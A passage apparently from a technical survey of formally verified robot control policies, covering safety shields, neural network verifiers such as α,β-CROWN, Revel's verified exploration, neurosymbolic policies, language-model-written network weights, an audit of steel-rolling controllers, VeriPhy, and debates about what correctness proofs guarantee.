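The shield prevented every failure. In seven of the 15 tasks, the network never failed and the shield never intervened, so those tasks show only that a shield adds little overhead. The filtered oscillator had the most interventions, although they affected fewer than 2% of its steps. About a quarter of those interventions were unnecessary.

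The shielded networks were also faster than the verified programs alone on all 15 tasks. On CartPole, for example, the shielded network took an average of 681 steps to reach a steady state, compared with 1,913 for the program.

A new shield can also protect an old network after conditions change. When Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, a network trained on the lighter one failed in 77 of 1,000 runs. Finding a shield for the heavier pendulum took 581 seconds, while training a network of that size took at least 1,500 seconds.

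Zhu and colleagues also used the network to find the program. In one version of the pendulum task, with a tight limit on the command, they could not train a safe weighted sum directly, but they quickly found one by imitating the network.

### What makes a program hard to verify

Loops are hard to verify because each pass needs its own copy of the variables. If the number of passes has a limit, the verifier can write out every pass. In the racing programs of Verma and colleagues, for example, the sum in each PID controller is five additions. Even a limited loop can create a huge number of cases. The Pong tree has 16 leaves, so 40 steps allow up to 16⁴⁰ sequences of decisions, or about 10⁴⁸. Z3 still finished in seconds, presumably because each contradiction it found ruled out many sequences. A loop without a limit, such as "while no apple is in view", needs its own invariant, and no algorithm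 can find one for every program.

**Nonlinear arithmetic** means multiplying variables by each other or applying functions such as sine. Solvers can in principle decide any question about polynomials of real numbers, but the time needed can grow extremely fast with the number of variables. With sines, no algorithm can decide every case, so researchers often replace the sine with a polynomial that approximates it. The usual degree-five polynomial is off by 0.000002 at 30 degrees, but at 180 degrees it gives 0.52 instead of 0.

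Zhu and colleagues measured how the degree of a barrier certificate affects the search for one. For a pendulum, they found no certificate of degree two within two hours, but found one of degree four in 23 seconds and one of degree eight in 24. For the platoon of eight cars, the search took 173 seconds at degree two and 540 at degree four, and found nothing within two hours at degree eight. Much of the difference comes from the number of unknown coefficients. A polynomial of degree eight in the pendulum's two variables has 45 coefficients, while one in the platoon's 16 variables has 735,471.

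Arrays are lists whose entries a program looks up by number. If a program changes entry i and then reads entry j, the solver has to consider both the case where i and j are equal and the case where they differ. Sorting adds more cases. The Flappy Bird program from an earlier section sorts a list of pipes, and three pipes have six possible orders while ten have 3.6 million.

**Library calls** run code that may be too large to translate into constraints or may not be available at all. The verifier then needs a contract, a statement of what the call can return. For a square root, the contract is that the result is not negative and its square equals the input. A function that finds an apple in a camera image has no such definition. One could assume it is always accurate to within 2 cm, but the proof would then depend on that assumption.

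### How far neural network verification has come

Researchers turned to programs in 2018 partly because the verification tools of the time could not handle networks such as the racing oracle, which had more than 720,000 weights. A leading tool today, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits on a network's output that hold for a whole region of inputs. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that it encloses each nonlinear operation between two linear functions, then combines these functions to get the limits.

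A network with two neurons shows why this helps. Its output is max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and the aim is to prove that the output is at most 1 for every x from −1 to 1. Each neuron alone can reach 1, so adding their separate limits only proves that the output is at most 2. But the first neuron is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second is at most (1 − x)/2, and these bounds add up to 1.

If the limits are too loose, the tool splits the region into parts and tries again on each, processing tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. It returns "true", "false" or, if it cannot decide, "unknown". *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) describes this behavior and uses the tool to prove invariants for systems with neural controllers.

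Network size alone is less of an obstacle to verification than it used to be. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports proofs for image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problems in the latest competition, which α,β-CROWN won, included networks with up to 138 million parameters. A problem's inclusion does not mean that any tool solved it.

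Most of the largest networks classify images, and the property usually proved about them is that the classification stays the same when the pixels change slightly. In one set of problems, each pixel can change by at most 1/255 of its range. Such a proof covers a tiny region around one image, whereas a proof about a controller has to cover every state the machine will operate in. A tool that divides each input's range into ten pieces produces 100 regions for two inputs and a million for six.

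The competition's control problems are therefore much smaller. One, with six inputs and 275 parameters, is to prove that a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable. For such problems, Li and colleagues combine the controller, the model of the machine and the Lyapunov function V into one calculation, and the tool checks that V decreases throughout a region. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues found the best network verifiers ineffective for proofs about a controller running indefinitely in a complex environment, but such proofs are now possible for small systems.

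If the environment has a finite number of states, it hardly matters whether the policy is a program or a network, because the model checker only uses the action the policy takes in each reachable state. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) checked networks with two layers of 32 neurons this way, in models with up to 16,496 states. Language models had written the networks' weights directly.

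In one task, a taxi had to complete two trips without carrying a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states, yet its probability of meeting the requirement was zero. An earlier version of the network chose optimally in only 37.9% of the states but always met the requirement. The share of good decisions is therefore a poor measure of safety if the bad ones occur in states that every run passes through.

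Programs and networks also differ in how people can repair them after a failed proof. Bastani and colleagues examined the losing Pong game, found the part of the tree responsible and added one condition. Gross's system gave the language model the computed probability, a sample of the network's decisions and one simulated run. The model then edited the weights, and the edited network met the requirement with probability 1.

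α,β-CROWN, one of the newer tools, accepts sines and hyperbolic tangents, so it may suit formulas like the HalfCheetah controller's better than Z3 does. A program with if-statements would first need splitting into its branches, because its output can jump when it switches branches.

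## Policies that combine programs and neural networks

A robot with a camera usually needs a neural network to turn pixels into the named quantities that a program uses. Networks can also take over some or all of the choice of action:

| Arrangement | What a reader can learn from the program | What people can prove |
|---|---|---|
| A network detects objects, and a program chooses the action | How the policy responds to the objects it receives | Properties of the response to the reported objects |
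| A program selects or blends neural skills | When each skill is in control | Which skill runs when, but little about its actions unless someone also checks the skill |
| A network chooses the action, and a verified program can overrule it | The fallback action and the permitted states | That the system never leaves the permitted states |

Readers can learn less of a policy's behavior from its program the further down the table it is, but people can still prove safety for the policies in the last row.

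### A program that acts on detected objects

Suppose the wall follower used a camera and a neural network to estimate its two distances. The program would stay the same and be just as readable. The proof would now show that the robot never drives ahead while the *estimated* distance in front is 30 cm or less.

*Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) presented NUDGE, whose policies are weighted logic rules about objects. In one game, the player must fetch a key and take it to a door. One rule is to go right if the player does not have the key and the key is to its right. Object detection can be uncertain, so each fact has a probability, such as 0.6 that an object is an enemy. The policy combines these probabilities with the rules' weights to get a probability for each action.

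NUDGE finds its rules by starting from simple ones and adding one condition at a time, keeping the rules that agree best with a trained neural policy. Reinforcement learning then tunes the rules' weights. In a game about matching keys to chests, the tuned rules scored 5.66, but with every weight set to 1 they scored 0.51, about the same as random play. Someone who reads the rules but ignores the weights can therefore misjudge the policy.

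The rules were easy to edit. In another game, a fish must eat smaller fish and avoid bigger ones. When the researchers changed the game so that color mattered instead of size, they replaced "is bigger" with "same color" in the rules, and the edited policy scored 3.26. A neural policy that they neither edited nor retrained scored −0.37.

These experiments did not test perception, because all the policies received the objects directly. *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains perception and policy together in a system called INSIGHT. Existing image models outlined the objects in about 10,000 frames per game, and a smaller network learned to predict their coordinates. A short formula computes a score for each action from these coordinates. The formula is trained to copy a neural policy that is trained at the same time,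 and this joint training also adjusts the perception network.

On nine Atari games, the formulas did about as well as a neural policy or better. In a driving simulator, they succeeded in 63% of runs and the neural policy in 49%.

Joint training also made the coordinates more accurate for the objects the formulas use. In the racing game Enduro, the average error fell from 12.2% of the screen's width or height to 6.7%. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, the error was still 14.8%, yet the policy scored slightly higher than a human player. With an error that large, a variable may not represent what its name suggests.

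The formulas still helped to reveal a fault in Pong. GPT-4's explanation of the formula showed that one decision depended more on the opponent's paddle than on the ball, a weakness Kohler and colleagues also found in their Pong program. But the explanation misdescribed the movement of the player's own paddle, possibly because the predicted coordinates fluctuated.

### Programs that give control to neural skills

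Objects and rules are a poor fit for quick, precise movements such as dodging and aiming. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, therefore ran a neural policy and a logic policy side by side. The probability of each action a is

π(a) = w × π_neural(a) + (1 − w) × π_logic(a)

The neural policy receives pixels and the logic policy receives objects. The weight w can come from a network or from readable rules. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders to rescue a young kangaroo, the rules include these:

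```
0.78   use the neural policy   if a monkey is close
0.51   use the neural policy   if a coconut is close
0.11   use the logic policy    if nothing is around
```

A language model wrote the rules, and training set the numbers. Scores below are on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player:

| Policy | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Donkey Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural (PPO) | 26.1 | 14.8 | 28.4 |
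| Neural (deep Q-learning) | 98.4 | 61.3 | 3.5 |
| Logic rules (NUDGE) | 112.1 | −3.6 | 1.7 |
| BlendRL | 474.4 | 94.7 | 48.4 |

BlendRL's neural policy had to learn to punch monkeys, shoot enemies and jump over barrels because the researchers deliberately did not tell the language model that the player can do these things. In Seaquest, PPO learned to shoot sharks but never surfaced for oxygen. BlendRL's logic rules handled surfacing and collecting divers, while its neural policy did the shooting.

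Blending the two policies makes it harder to prove what the player will do. Suppose the neural policy's weight w is 0.9, the logic policy climbs with probability 0.8 and the neural policy climbs with probability 0.05. The player then climbs with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.125. We would therefore learn little about the player's actions from a proof that the logic policy usually climbs in this situation. Shindo and colleagues mention an alternative, a hard switch that puts the neural policy in control only when w is above 0.5. Proofs about the logic policy's actions would then hold for the player in all other states.

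How much of the behavior is readable can also change during training. On Seaquest, the logic policy was mostly in control early in training, but control shifted toward the neural policy as the agent survived longer and met more enemies.

Programs can also call networks for single steps. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, a program runs keyboard shortcuts and file operations directly, but calls a model to find the click target in a screenshot. A reader can follow the order of the steps but cannot tell from the program whether a click will land in the right place.

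A model checker can handle a neural skill that has few possible inputs. Serbinowska and colleagues put a network into a drone's behavior tree to steer it around 22 obstacles on a 10 by 10 grid. The network's inputs are the positions of the drone and the goal, which have 10,000 combinations. BehaVerify ran the network on all of them and replaced it with a table of its outputs.

Of the two networks tested, one was right on all its training data and the other on 99.95%. The checker proved that neither ever flies into an obstacle, and that the perfect network always reaches its goal unless the goal is inside an obstacle. The other network could get stuck and never arrive. This method would not work with a camera, since even a 10 by 10 black-and-white image has about 10³⁰ possible values.

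### Revel: proved safety during training

The 2019 shield of Zhu and colleagues protects a network that has already finished training. A robot that learns by trial and error can also do damage during training. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, addressed this with a method called Revel, which keeps every policy tried during training within a proved region. Each policy has this form:

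```
if every possible next state after f(s) lies in φ then f(s)
else g(s)
```

Here f is a neural network, g is a verified program that serves as the shield, and φ is the inductive invariant that proves g safe. A worst-case model of the environment determines which next states are possible.

In the previous section's example, a robot moves by 0.1u per step, give or take 0.05, and the policy u = −x keeps it between −1 and 1. Suppose this policy is the shield. If the robot is at 0.9 and the network outputs u = 0.4, the next position lies between 0.89 and 0.99, so the shield allows the command. If the network outputs u = 1, the robot could reach 1.05, so the shield replaces the command with −0.9, which takes the robot to between 0.76 and 0.86.

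Training starts from a shield and invariant that a person constructs by hand. Each round has three steps, much like PROPEL's loop of correcting a program and projecting the result back to a program:

1. **Lift:** Train the network to imitate the current shield.
2. **Update:** Improve the network by reinforcement learning. The shield and invariant stay fixed, so the combined policy remains safe whatever the network learns.
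3. **Project:** Fit a new shield to the improved policy, and prove the new shield safe.

The shield is a list of linear controllers, each for one region of states. The projection step refines the shield by splitting a region in two and fitting a separate controller to each half. It keeps the new shield only if the new shield imitates the combined policy more closely than the old one did.

The fitting must never produce an unsafe controller, so before each change Revel finds a range of weights around the current ones for which every controller is provably safe. It then adjusts the weights to imitate the network, and if they leave the range, it moves them back to the nearest point inside. Suppose the shield is u = −kx and k starts at 1. With k at 0.5, a robot at 1 moves to at most 0.95 + 0.05 = 1, which is still allowed, but with k at 0.4 it could reach 1.01, which is not. If imitation lowers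 k to 0.4, Revel moves it back to 0.5.

The proofs never involve the network. This mattered because the best tools of the time could not verify any of the networks in these experiments within half an hour.

Anderson and colleagues tested Revel on ten control tasks. They compared it with DDPG, whose reward included a penalty for safety violations, and with CPO (constrained policy optimization), a method designed to limit such violations. Both broke the safety rules in eight of the ten tasks, while Revel's proofs rule out violations under the worst-case model. The table shows six tasks, with the average number of violations per training run and Revel's training time:

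| Task | DDPG violations | CPO violations | Revel, network training | Revel, shield updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 32 min | 89 min |
| Noisy road | 1,130 | 8,526 | 16 min | 213 min |
| Obstacle, second version | 96 | 119 | 73 min | 361 min |
| Pendulum | 92 | 9,906 | 22 min | 2 min |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 18 min | 1 min |
| Car racing | 4,956 | 22 | 73 min | 265 min |

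Revel enforced safety with little loss of performance on most tasks, doing about as well as DDPG or better on seven of the ten. The main drawback was computing time. Shield updates took 87% of the training time on average, excluding the pendulum and cruise control tasks, whose safety properties are simple.

On four tasks, Revel also did better than a version that never updated its shield, by a wide margin on two of them. In cruise control, the car must follow another as closely as possible. The version with the fixed shield braked early. Revel closed the gap faster and braked later without crashing, while DDPG and CPO both hit the car in front.

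Anderson and colleagues proved a regret bound that, like PROPEL's, relies on strong assumptions such as convexity. The bound has an extra term that grows with the probability that the shield intervenes, because the network learns nothing useful from steps the shield controls.

The final policy still contains the network. The policy's readable part shows what happens when the network's action is rejected, which rarely happened in the 2019 shield tests. The proof covers safety but not progress, and it depends on a worst-case model that the researchers built by hand for each task and kept fixed during training.

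A guard can also protect a policy that uses a camera. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) used object detection to enforce formal safety constraints on such policies, and saw no unsafe behavior on any of their test problems. But this kind of guard can only take into account objects the detector finds.

### Programs written as network weights

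In November 2026, several studies tested a different combination, in which a language model writes the weights of a neural network directly, without training it. Researchers call this weight-space programming. Gross describes how such weights can encode a rule. The function relu(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If the wall follower's front sensor reports whole centimeters, the condition "front > 30" becomes

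g₁ = relu(front − 30) − relu(front − 31)

At 80 cm this is 50 − 49 = 1, and at 25 cm it is 0. If g₂ encodes "right > 20" in the same way, relu(g₁ + g₂ − 1) is 1 only when both conditions are true. A large weight from that neuron to the output for "curve-right" completes the rule.

In Gross's method, the language model receives a formal model of the environment and the property to satisfy. It writes all the neural network's weights and lists 5 to 20 states with the action it intends in each, which helps catch errors in the weights. It can also correct the network using a list of optimal actions. The last step is the model checking and repair described in the previous section.

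Two language models wrote 18 policies for three small environments. Before any corrections, all 18 had the highest possible probability of satisfying the property being checked. Six of them were for a taxi that had to make two trips. When Gross added a third trip, four of the six always completed it and two never did. The original check could not detect this fault because it stopped after the second trip.

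In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) had language models write players for 20 unpublished games from the games' source code. When the four strongest models designed their own networks, the results were still largely programs, with 93% of the weights exactly zero and most of the others small whole numbers or powers of two. These networks solved 68% to 90% of the test episodes on new levels, while Python programs by the same models solved 97% to 100% and ran faster.

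Training can make a written policy worse, although one hope for the neural format is that training will improve it. In Lehmann's tests with a fixed network design, standard PPO training reduced success from 50% to 1%. Random changes as small as a ten-millionth of the typical weight were enough to cause much of this drop.

In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Oksanen (2026) gave two language models a steering network with 253 weights, all set to zero, and let each test up to 25 versions in simulation. The better controller had an average error of 4.9 cm, compared with 7.0 cm for pure pursuit, a standard steering method. The controllers also steered a real tractor without human intervention, with errors similar to those of pure pursuit. Oksanen checked that the steering is stable for small deviations from a straight path, but this does not prove that the tractor stays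 on its path.

The better controller used only 53 of its 253 weights. It had a structure that a control engineer would recognize, with an outer loop that corrects the tractor's position and heading and an inner loop that controls the steering angle. Further training with PPO reduced the error to 3.1 cm but made all 253 weights nonzero.

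## What a correctness proof leaves unverified

A proof about a policy program has the form "if these assumptions hold, the robot is safe". The algebra can be perfect and the robot can still crash because one of the assumptions is false. Take the robot on a line that moves by 0.1u + w per step, with a disturbance w of at most 0.05 in either direction. The policy u = −x provably keeps it between −1 and 1, but the proof depends on seven assumptions:

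| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The specification covers everything that matters | The robot also has to reach a charger at 0.8, but the policy keeps steering it back to zero |
| The model of the robot and its environment is right | A sloping floor shifts the robot by 0.2 per step |
| The sensor readings are right | The sensor is off by 0.6 |
| The computer's arithmetic is exact | The processor drops the decimals, so a command of −0.99 becomes 0 |
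| The policy runs on time | The computer freezes for 21 steps while the last command stays in force |
| The compiler and middleware (the software between the program and the hardware) work correctly | The motor driver reverses the sign of every command |
| The prover is right | It crashes, and another tool takes the result for a success |

### 174 steel-rolling controllers

In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Nima Siboni and colleagues compared what they had proved about a hot-rolling controller with what happened in simulation. In hot rolling, a mill presses a hot slab of steel thinner over several passes. For each pass, the controller chooses how many millimeters to take off, how long to wait and how fast to turn the rolls. The finished steel should have the right thickness, temperature and grain size (the size of its crystals).

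The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the controllers, in Python. In each iteration it described three strategies, picked one, turned it into code and ran the code on eight simulated jobs. It then received a detailed breakdown of the scores and either refined the best controller so far or tried something different.

Half of the 52 search runs found their best controller by about the fourth iteration. In hindsight, runs of 10 to 20 iterations made the best use of a fixed budget. The best run length isn't known in advance for a new problem, so the researchers also tried a standard restart schedule, with runs of 5, 5, 10, 5, 5, 10, 20 iterations and so on. In theory, this schedule is never much slower than the best fixed run length. It reached a score of 51.6 in 160 iterations. The best controller from the 52 runs, which took 730 iterations in total, scored 55.5. A simple hand-written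 baseline scored 41.0.

Siboni and colleagues then audited 174 controllers, 156 from the restart schedule and 18 from the run that produced the best one. The audit scans the code for forbidden operations, estimates the range of each output and uses Z3 to check a list of specifications. It uses 207 test inputs to check whatever Z3 cannot handle. Auditing a typical controller takes 0.05 seconds.

Z3 proved three safety properties for all 174 controllers:

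- No pass makes the slab thinner than its target.
- No pass takes off more than the mill's limit.
- No pass takes off a negative amount.

These proofs do not show that the controller chooses well among the reductions available to it. Before each pass, it receives a list of the reductions it may choose, and the proofs show that every reduction on the list has all three properties. A program that always chose a reduction of zero could be proved correct in the same way.

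### How the best controller got stuck

The researchers next tried the controllers on 42 jobs unlike those in the search, such as thicker slabs and thinner targets. The best controller never finished five of them, while the hand-written baseline failed on two.

In one of the five jobs, the controller had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm. Its rule for the size of the next pass amounts to this:

```
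if remaining ≤ largest allowed pass then remaining
else thickness × (1 − exp(−strain))
```

"Remaining" is the thickness still to come off. The strain is 0.8 or 0.4 if the grains are still too large and 0.1 otherwise.

After several passes, the slab was 5.400015 mm thick, so 3.400015 mm remained to be removed. The mill works in steps of 0.1 mm, which made the largest allowed pass 3.4 mm. The first condition therefore failed by 0.000015 mm, and the controller used the second line instead. With a strain of 0.1, that line gives 5.4 × 0.095, or about 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores any pass below 1 mm, so the slab stayed the same thickness and the controller kept requesting 0.5 mm until the job reached its limit of 25 passes.

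The allowed passes are all whole tenths of a millimeter and never exceed the remaining thickness, so the first condition can hold only if the remaining thickness is an exact number of tenths. It usually was, because the jobs started at whole millimeters and every pass removed whole tenths.

The controller never violated a safety property, because it left the slab too thick rather than too thin. The audit had no progress property. Siboni and colleagues suggest requiring the controller to request at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and a 1 mm pass is allowed. The program that always chooses zero would fail this check.

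The proofs also covered only targets from 5 to 15 mm, which excludes a target of 2 mm, but the same fault occurs within that range. With a target of 5 mm, the controller requests 2.0 mm at a thickness of 7.00 mm but only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm. A progress check over that range could therefore have exposed the fault.

One remedy is to keep several controllers. For each new job, the researchers simulated four complementary controllers and used the one with the best result. One set of four failed on only one of the 42 jobs, and another completed them all. Because this method relies on the simulator, it would not help with a fault that appears only in a real mill.

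The specifications also left out forces. On a separate set of 81 jobs, the best controller exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 times for the baseline. The reward penalized such passes, but the specifications covered only the controller's choices. The force depends on how the steel responds, so proving that it stays within a limit would require a model of hot steel.

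Engineers can look for gaps in a specification by deliberately breaking a program and checking whether it still passes verification. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues did this with verified server software that keeps copies of the same data on several computers. They changed seven lines to disable the code that discards duplicate requests, and the software still passed verification. They also built a tool that makes such changes at random, but it needed thousands of attempts for one of the functions they tested.

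### When the model or the sensor is wrong

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) guards against a wrong model with a runtime monitor, a small program that checks whether the real system still behaves as the model predicts. ModelPlex derives the monitor automatically from the verified model and proves that the monitor checks the right conditions. If a check fails, a fallback action takes over.

The running example is a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose the tank has a capacity of 10 liters, contains 9, and has a controller that acts at least every 2 seconds. The verified rule limits the net inflow to the free space divided by the longest delay between actions, here 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 liters per second. After the full 2 seconds, the tank contains at most 10 liters.

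Suppose a valve sticks and lets in 0.8 liters per second. If the next reading comes after 1 second, the tank contains 9.8 liters instead of the expected 9.5, and the fallback can still close the inlet. If the reading comes after 2 seconds, the tank has already overflowed, because 1.6 liters have flowed in and it had room for only 1.

The monitor therefore detects a wrong model, but may do so too late. Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee a safe fallback only if the real system's deviation from the model has a known limit. For example, if the inflow is never more than 0.3 liters per second above the command, the controller can stay safe by commanding at most 0.2. The tank then fills more slowly, even when the valve works.

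Sensor errors can go directly into a proof. Suppose the sensor of the robot on a line reports x + e instead of x. The policy then commands u = −(x + e), and the next position is

0.9x − 0.1e + w

If x is within 1 of zero and the sensor error e is at most 0.5 in either direction, the next position is at most 0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 1 from zero, so the proof still holds. With an error of 0.6, the robot can leave the interval. At x = 1, the sensor may read 0.4, which gives a command of −0.4. The robot moves to 0.96, and the disturbance can push it to 1.01.

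In general, the robot's distance from zero never exceeds 0.5 plus the largest sensor error. If the sensor may be off by 0.6, an engineer can still prove that the robot stays within 1.1 of zero. If that is too far, the robot needs a better sensor or a different policy.

The steel-rolling study tested sensor errors but did not prove anything about them. Random noise of up to 5% lowered the scores but caused no stalls. The study tested each noise level on only nine simulated jobs, all similar to those in the search.

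### Carrying a proof through to a real robot

Provers often treat the numbers in a program as exact, but computers round them. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a test of whether the sum is at most 0.3 fails. The steel-rolling stall may have begun the same way. Near 100, neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.000008 apart, so a few rounding steps on a 100 mm slab could produce an excess of 0.000015 mm.

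Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, addressed rounding, timing and compilation together. Their small wheeled robot drives along a corridor and must not hit an obstacle. It may drive at up to V, its top speed, only if its distance d from the obstacle satisfies

d ≥ εV

where ε is the longest time until the controller runs again. Otherwise, the robot must stop. With ε at 0.22 seconds and V at 25 cm per second, it needs at least 5.5 cm.

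VeriPhy turns this model into a program in four steps:

1. The engineer proves the model safe in a theorem prover called KeYmaera X.
2. VeriPhy generates a "sandbox" around an unverified controller. Like a shield, the sandbox checks each command and replaces an unsafe one with a stop. It also includes a ModelPlex monitor for the environment.
3. Pairs of 32-bit whole numbers, a lower and an upper limit, replace the exact numbers. A comparison can now be true, false or unknown, and the sandbox treats "unknown" as unsafe.
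4. CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, translates the sandbox into machine code.

For example, if the distance is computed only as a range from 5.4 to 5.6 cm, it could be above or below the 5.5 cm threshold, so the robot stops. It may stop slightly early, but rounding can never make it drive when it should have stopped.

In one test, a deliberately faulty controller switched to top speed near an obstacle. The sandbox took over, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away.

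The theorem about the sandbox program assumes that the laser's distance readings are exact, but they were off by up to 3 cm. Bohrer and colleagues added a safety margin of about 3 cm for sensor and motor errors. The laser also detected only about 94% of obstacles, and the margin does not help with those it missed.

Timing also left little margin. A control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because the distance sensor had only a slow Python driver. If one cycle took 400 milliseconds, the robot could travel 10 cm before its next decision, although the rule had required only 5.5 cm of free space. The monitor checks the elapsed time but can report a delay only after it has happened. To make delays less likely, the sandbox clears unused memory after every cycle, so that a long cleanup does not interrupt the robot at a bad moment.

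Most of the work on VeriPhy went into the tools. It uses three theorem provers, and its proof checker required about 7,000 new lines of formal proof on top of an existing 15,000. To use it on another robot, an engineer only has to prove the new model safe and supply the drivers, since the rest is automatic. The result still relies on unproved parts, including the cores of two of the provers (about 12,000 lines of code), a hand-written parser, the arithmetic solvers and the drivers.

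The same group later applied the approach to ground robots that follow waypoints, according to the project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*. *From Timed Automata to Go* also combines verified code generation with runtime monitoring for systems that include older, unverified software. Ingrand runs the verified behavior-tree model itself on the robot, which avoids a separate translation.

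### Bugs around verified code

Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three verified server systems for more than eight months and found 16:

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in two pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | Any program passed if the prover crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A check meant to catch inconsistent data could never fail |

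The first example is a false assumption about middleware. The programmers expected one call to the operating system to always return a complete request, but the network may deliver only part of it. A robot that receives sensor readings over a network can have the same problem.

Another crash happened in code that a tool generated from a verified program. The code built a list by calling itself once for every entry. When a server had fallen behind by more than 500,000 requests, these calls used up the memory reserved for them. The list would have been correct, but the proof did not cover memory use.

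The steel-rolling audit has a similar gap, because its proofs cover only runs in which the controller returns an action. In five simulated jobs, controllers from the restart schedule crashed because they tried to read past the end of the list of reductions. The mill's limit in these jobs was 60 mm, but the audit had covered limits only up to 50 mm.

Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for the places where verified and unverified code meet. The tests duplicate and reorder network messages, for example, and simulate disk errors. They detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but measuring how well they find unknown bugs would require a study of other systems.

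### Proofs of false statements

In the server software with the faulty prover check, the prover's output gave a count of errors, followed by a note if the prover had crashed. The build tool read only the error count, so it treated a crash as a result with no errors and even accepted a program containing a false assertion.

The steel-rolling audit also proved false statements at first. One specification required that a thicker slab never get a smaller reduction. Z3 can check only code that the audit tool has translated into constraints. When the tool could not translate a line that changed a variable, it kept the variable's old value.

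For the best controller, this left the reduction at a constant zero. A constant never falls as the slab gets thicker, so Z3 proved the specification. The real controller violates it, because it takes a 2.0 mm pass at a thickness of 7.00 mm but only a 0.7 mm pass at 7.05 mm. The tool proved the specification in this way for 63 controllers and reported it as refuted for 45 others. The random tests also missed the best controller's violation.

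A second specification required a longer wait for smaller grains. The tool compared a fixed formula with itself instead of comparing two outputs of the controller, so all 174 controllers passed.

Siboni and colleagues found these faults when they ran the audit on all the controllers. The corrected tool treats a value as unknown if the tool cannot translate the code that sets it. It now proves the second specification for 98 controllers and the first for none.

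VeriPhy reduces this risk by using a separately verified program to recheck each proof, which KeYmaera X exports as a list of steps. The recheck takes 6.5 seconds for the corridor robot. A fault in KeYmaera X alone should therefore not allow a false proof to pass. However, the checker accepts the arithmetic solver's answers without verifying them.

### Can anyone prove what a machine will do?

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, argued that nobody can prove how a program will behave when it runs. He reasoned that mathematicians can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, which people can learn about only from experience, and experience never gives certainty. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable general method for guaranteeing how programs perform is "not even a theoretical possibility".

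Ten researchers replied in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They wrote that Fetzer had attacked a position nobody held, because proponents of verification had never promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare had promised this when he wrote that pure deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal every consequence of running it. Fetzer also denied calling verification useless. He said he objected to pursuing it in the false belief that it guarantees performance.

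Other replies accepted that proofs about machines are conditional and defended them on that basis. The logician Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, points out that all applied mathematics is conditional in the same way. A theorem about a bridge is about a model of the bridge, and engineers rely on it as far as they have reason to trust the model. Barwise also summarizes a reply by John Dobson and Brian Randell, who hold that a correctness proof shows only that certain kinds of error cannot occur.

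The study of verified servers supports this last view. The proofs covered the servers' protocols, the complicated rules that keep the servers consistent. Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for mistakes in these protocols and found none. Similar systems without proofs have many such mistakes, even after years of use.

Barwise argues that models of computers are better than most, because people build computers and know how they work. This helps less with robots, because a processor's designers make sure that it adds correctly, but nobody designs a warehouse floor to have exactly the friction in a model. For a robot, Fetzer's doubts therefore apply more to the floor, the sensors and the people nearby than to the processor.
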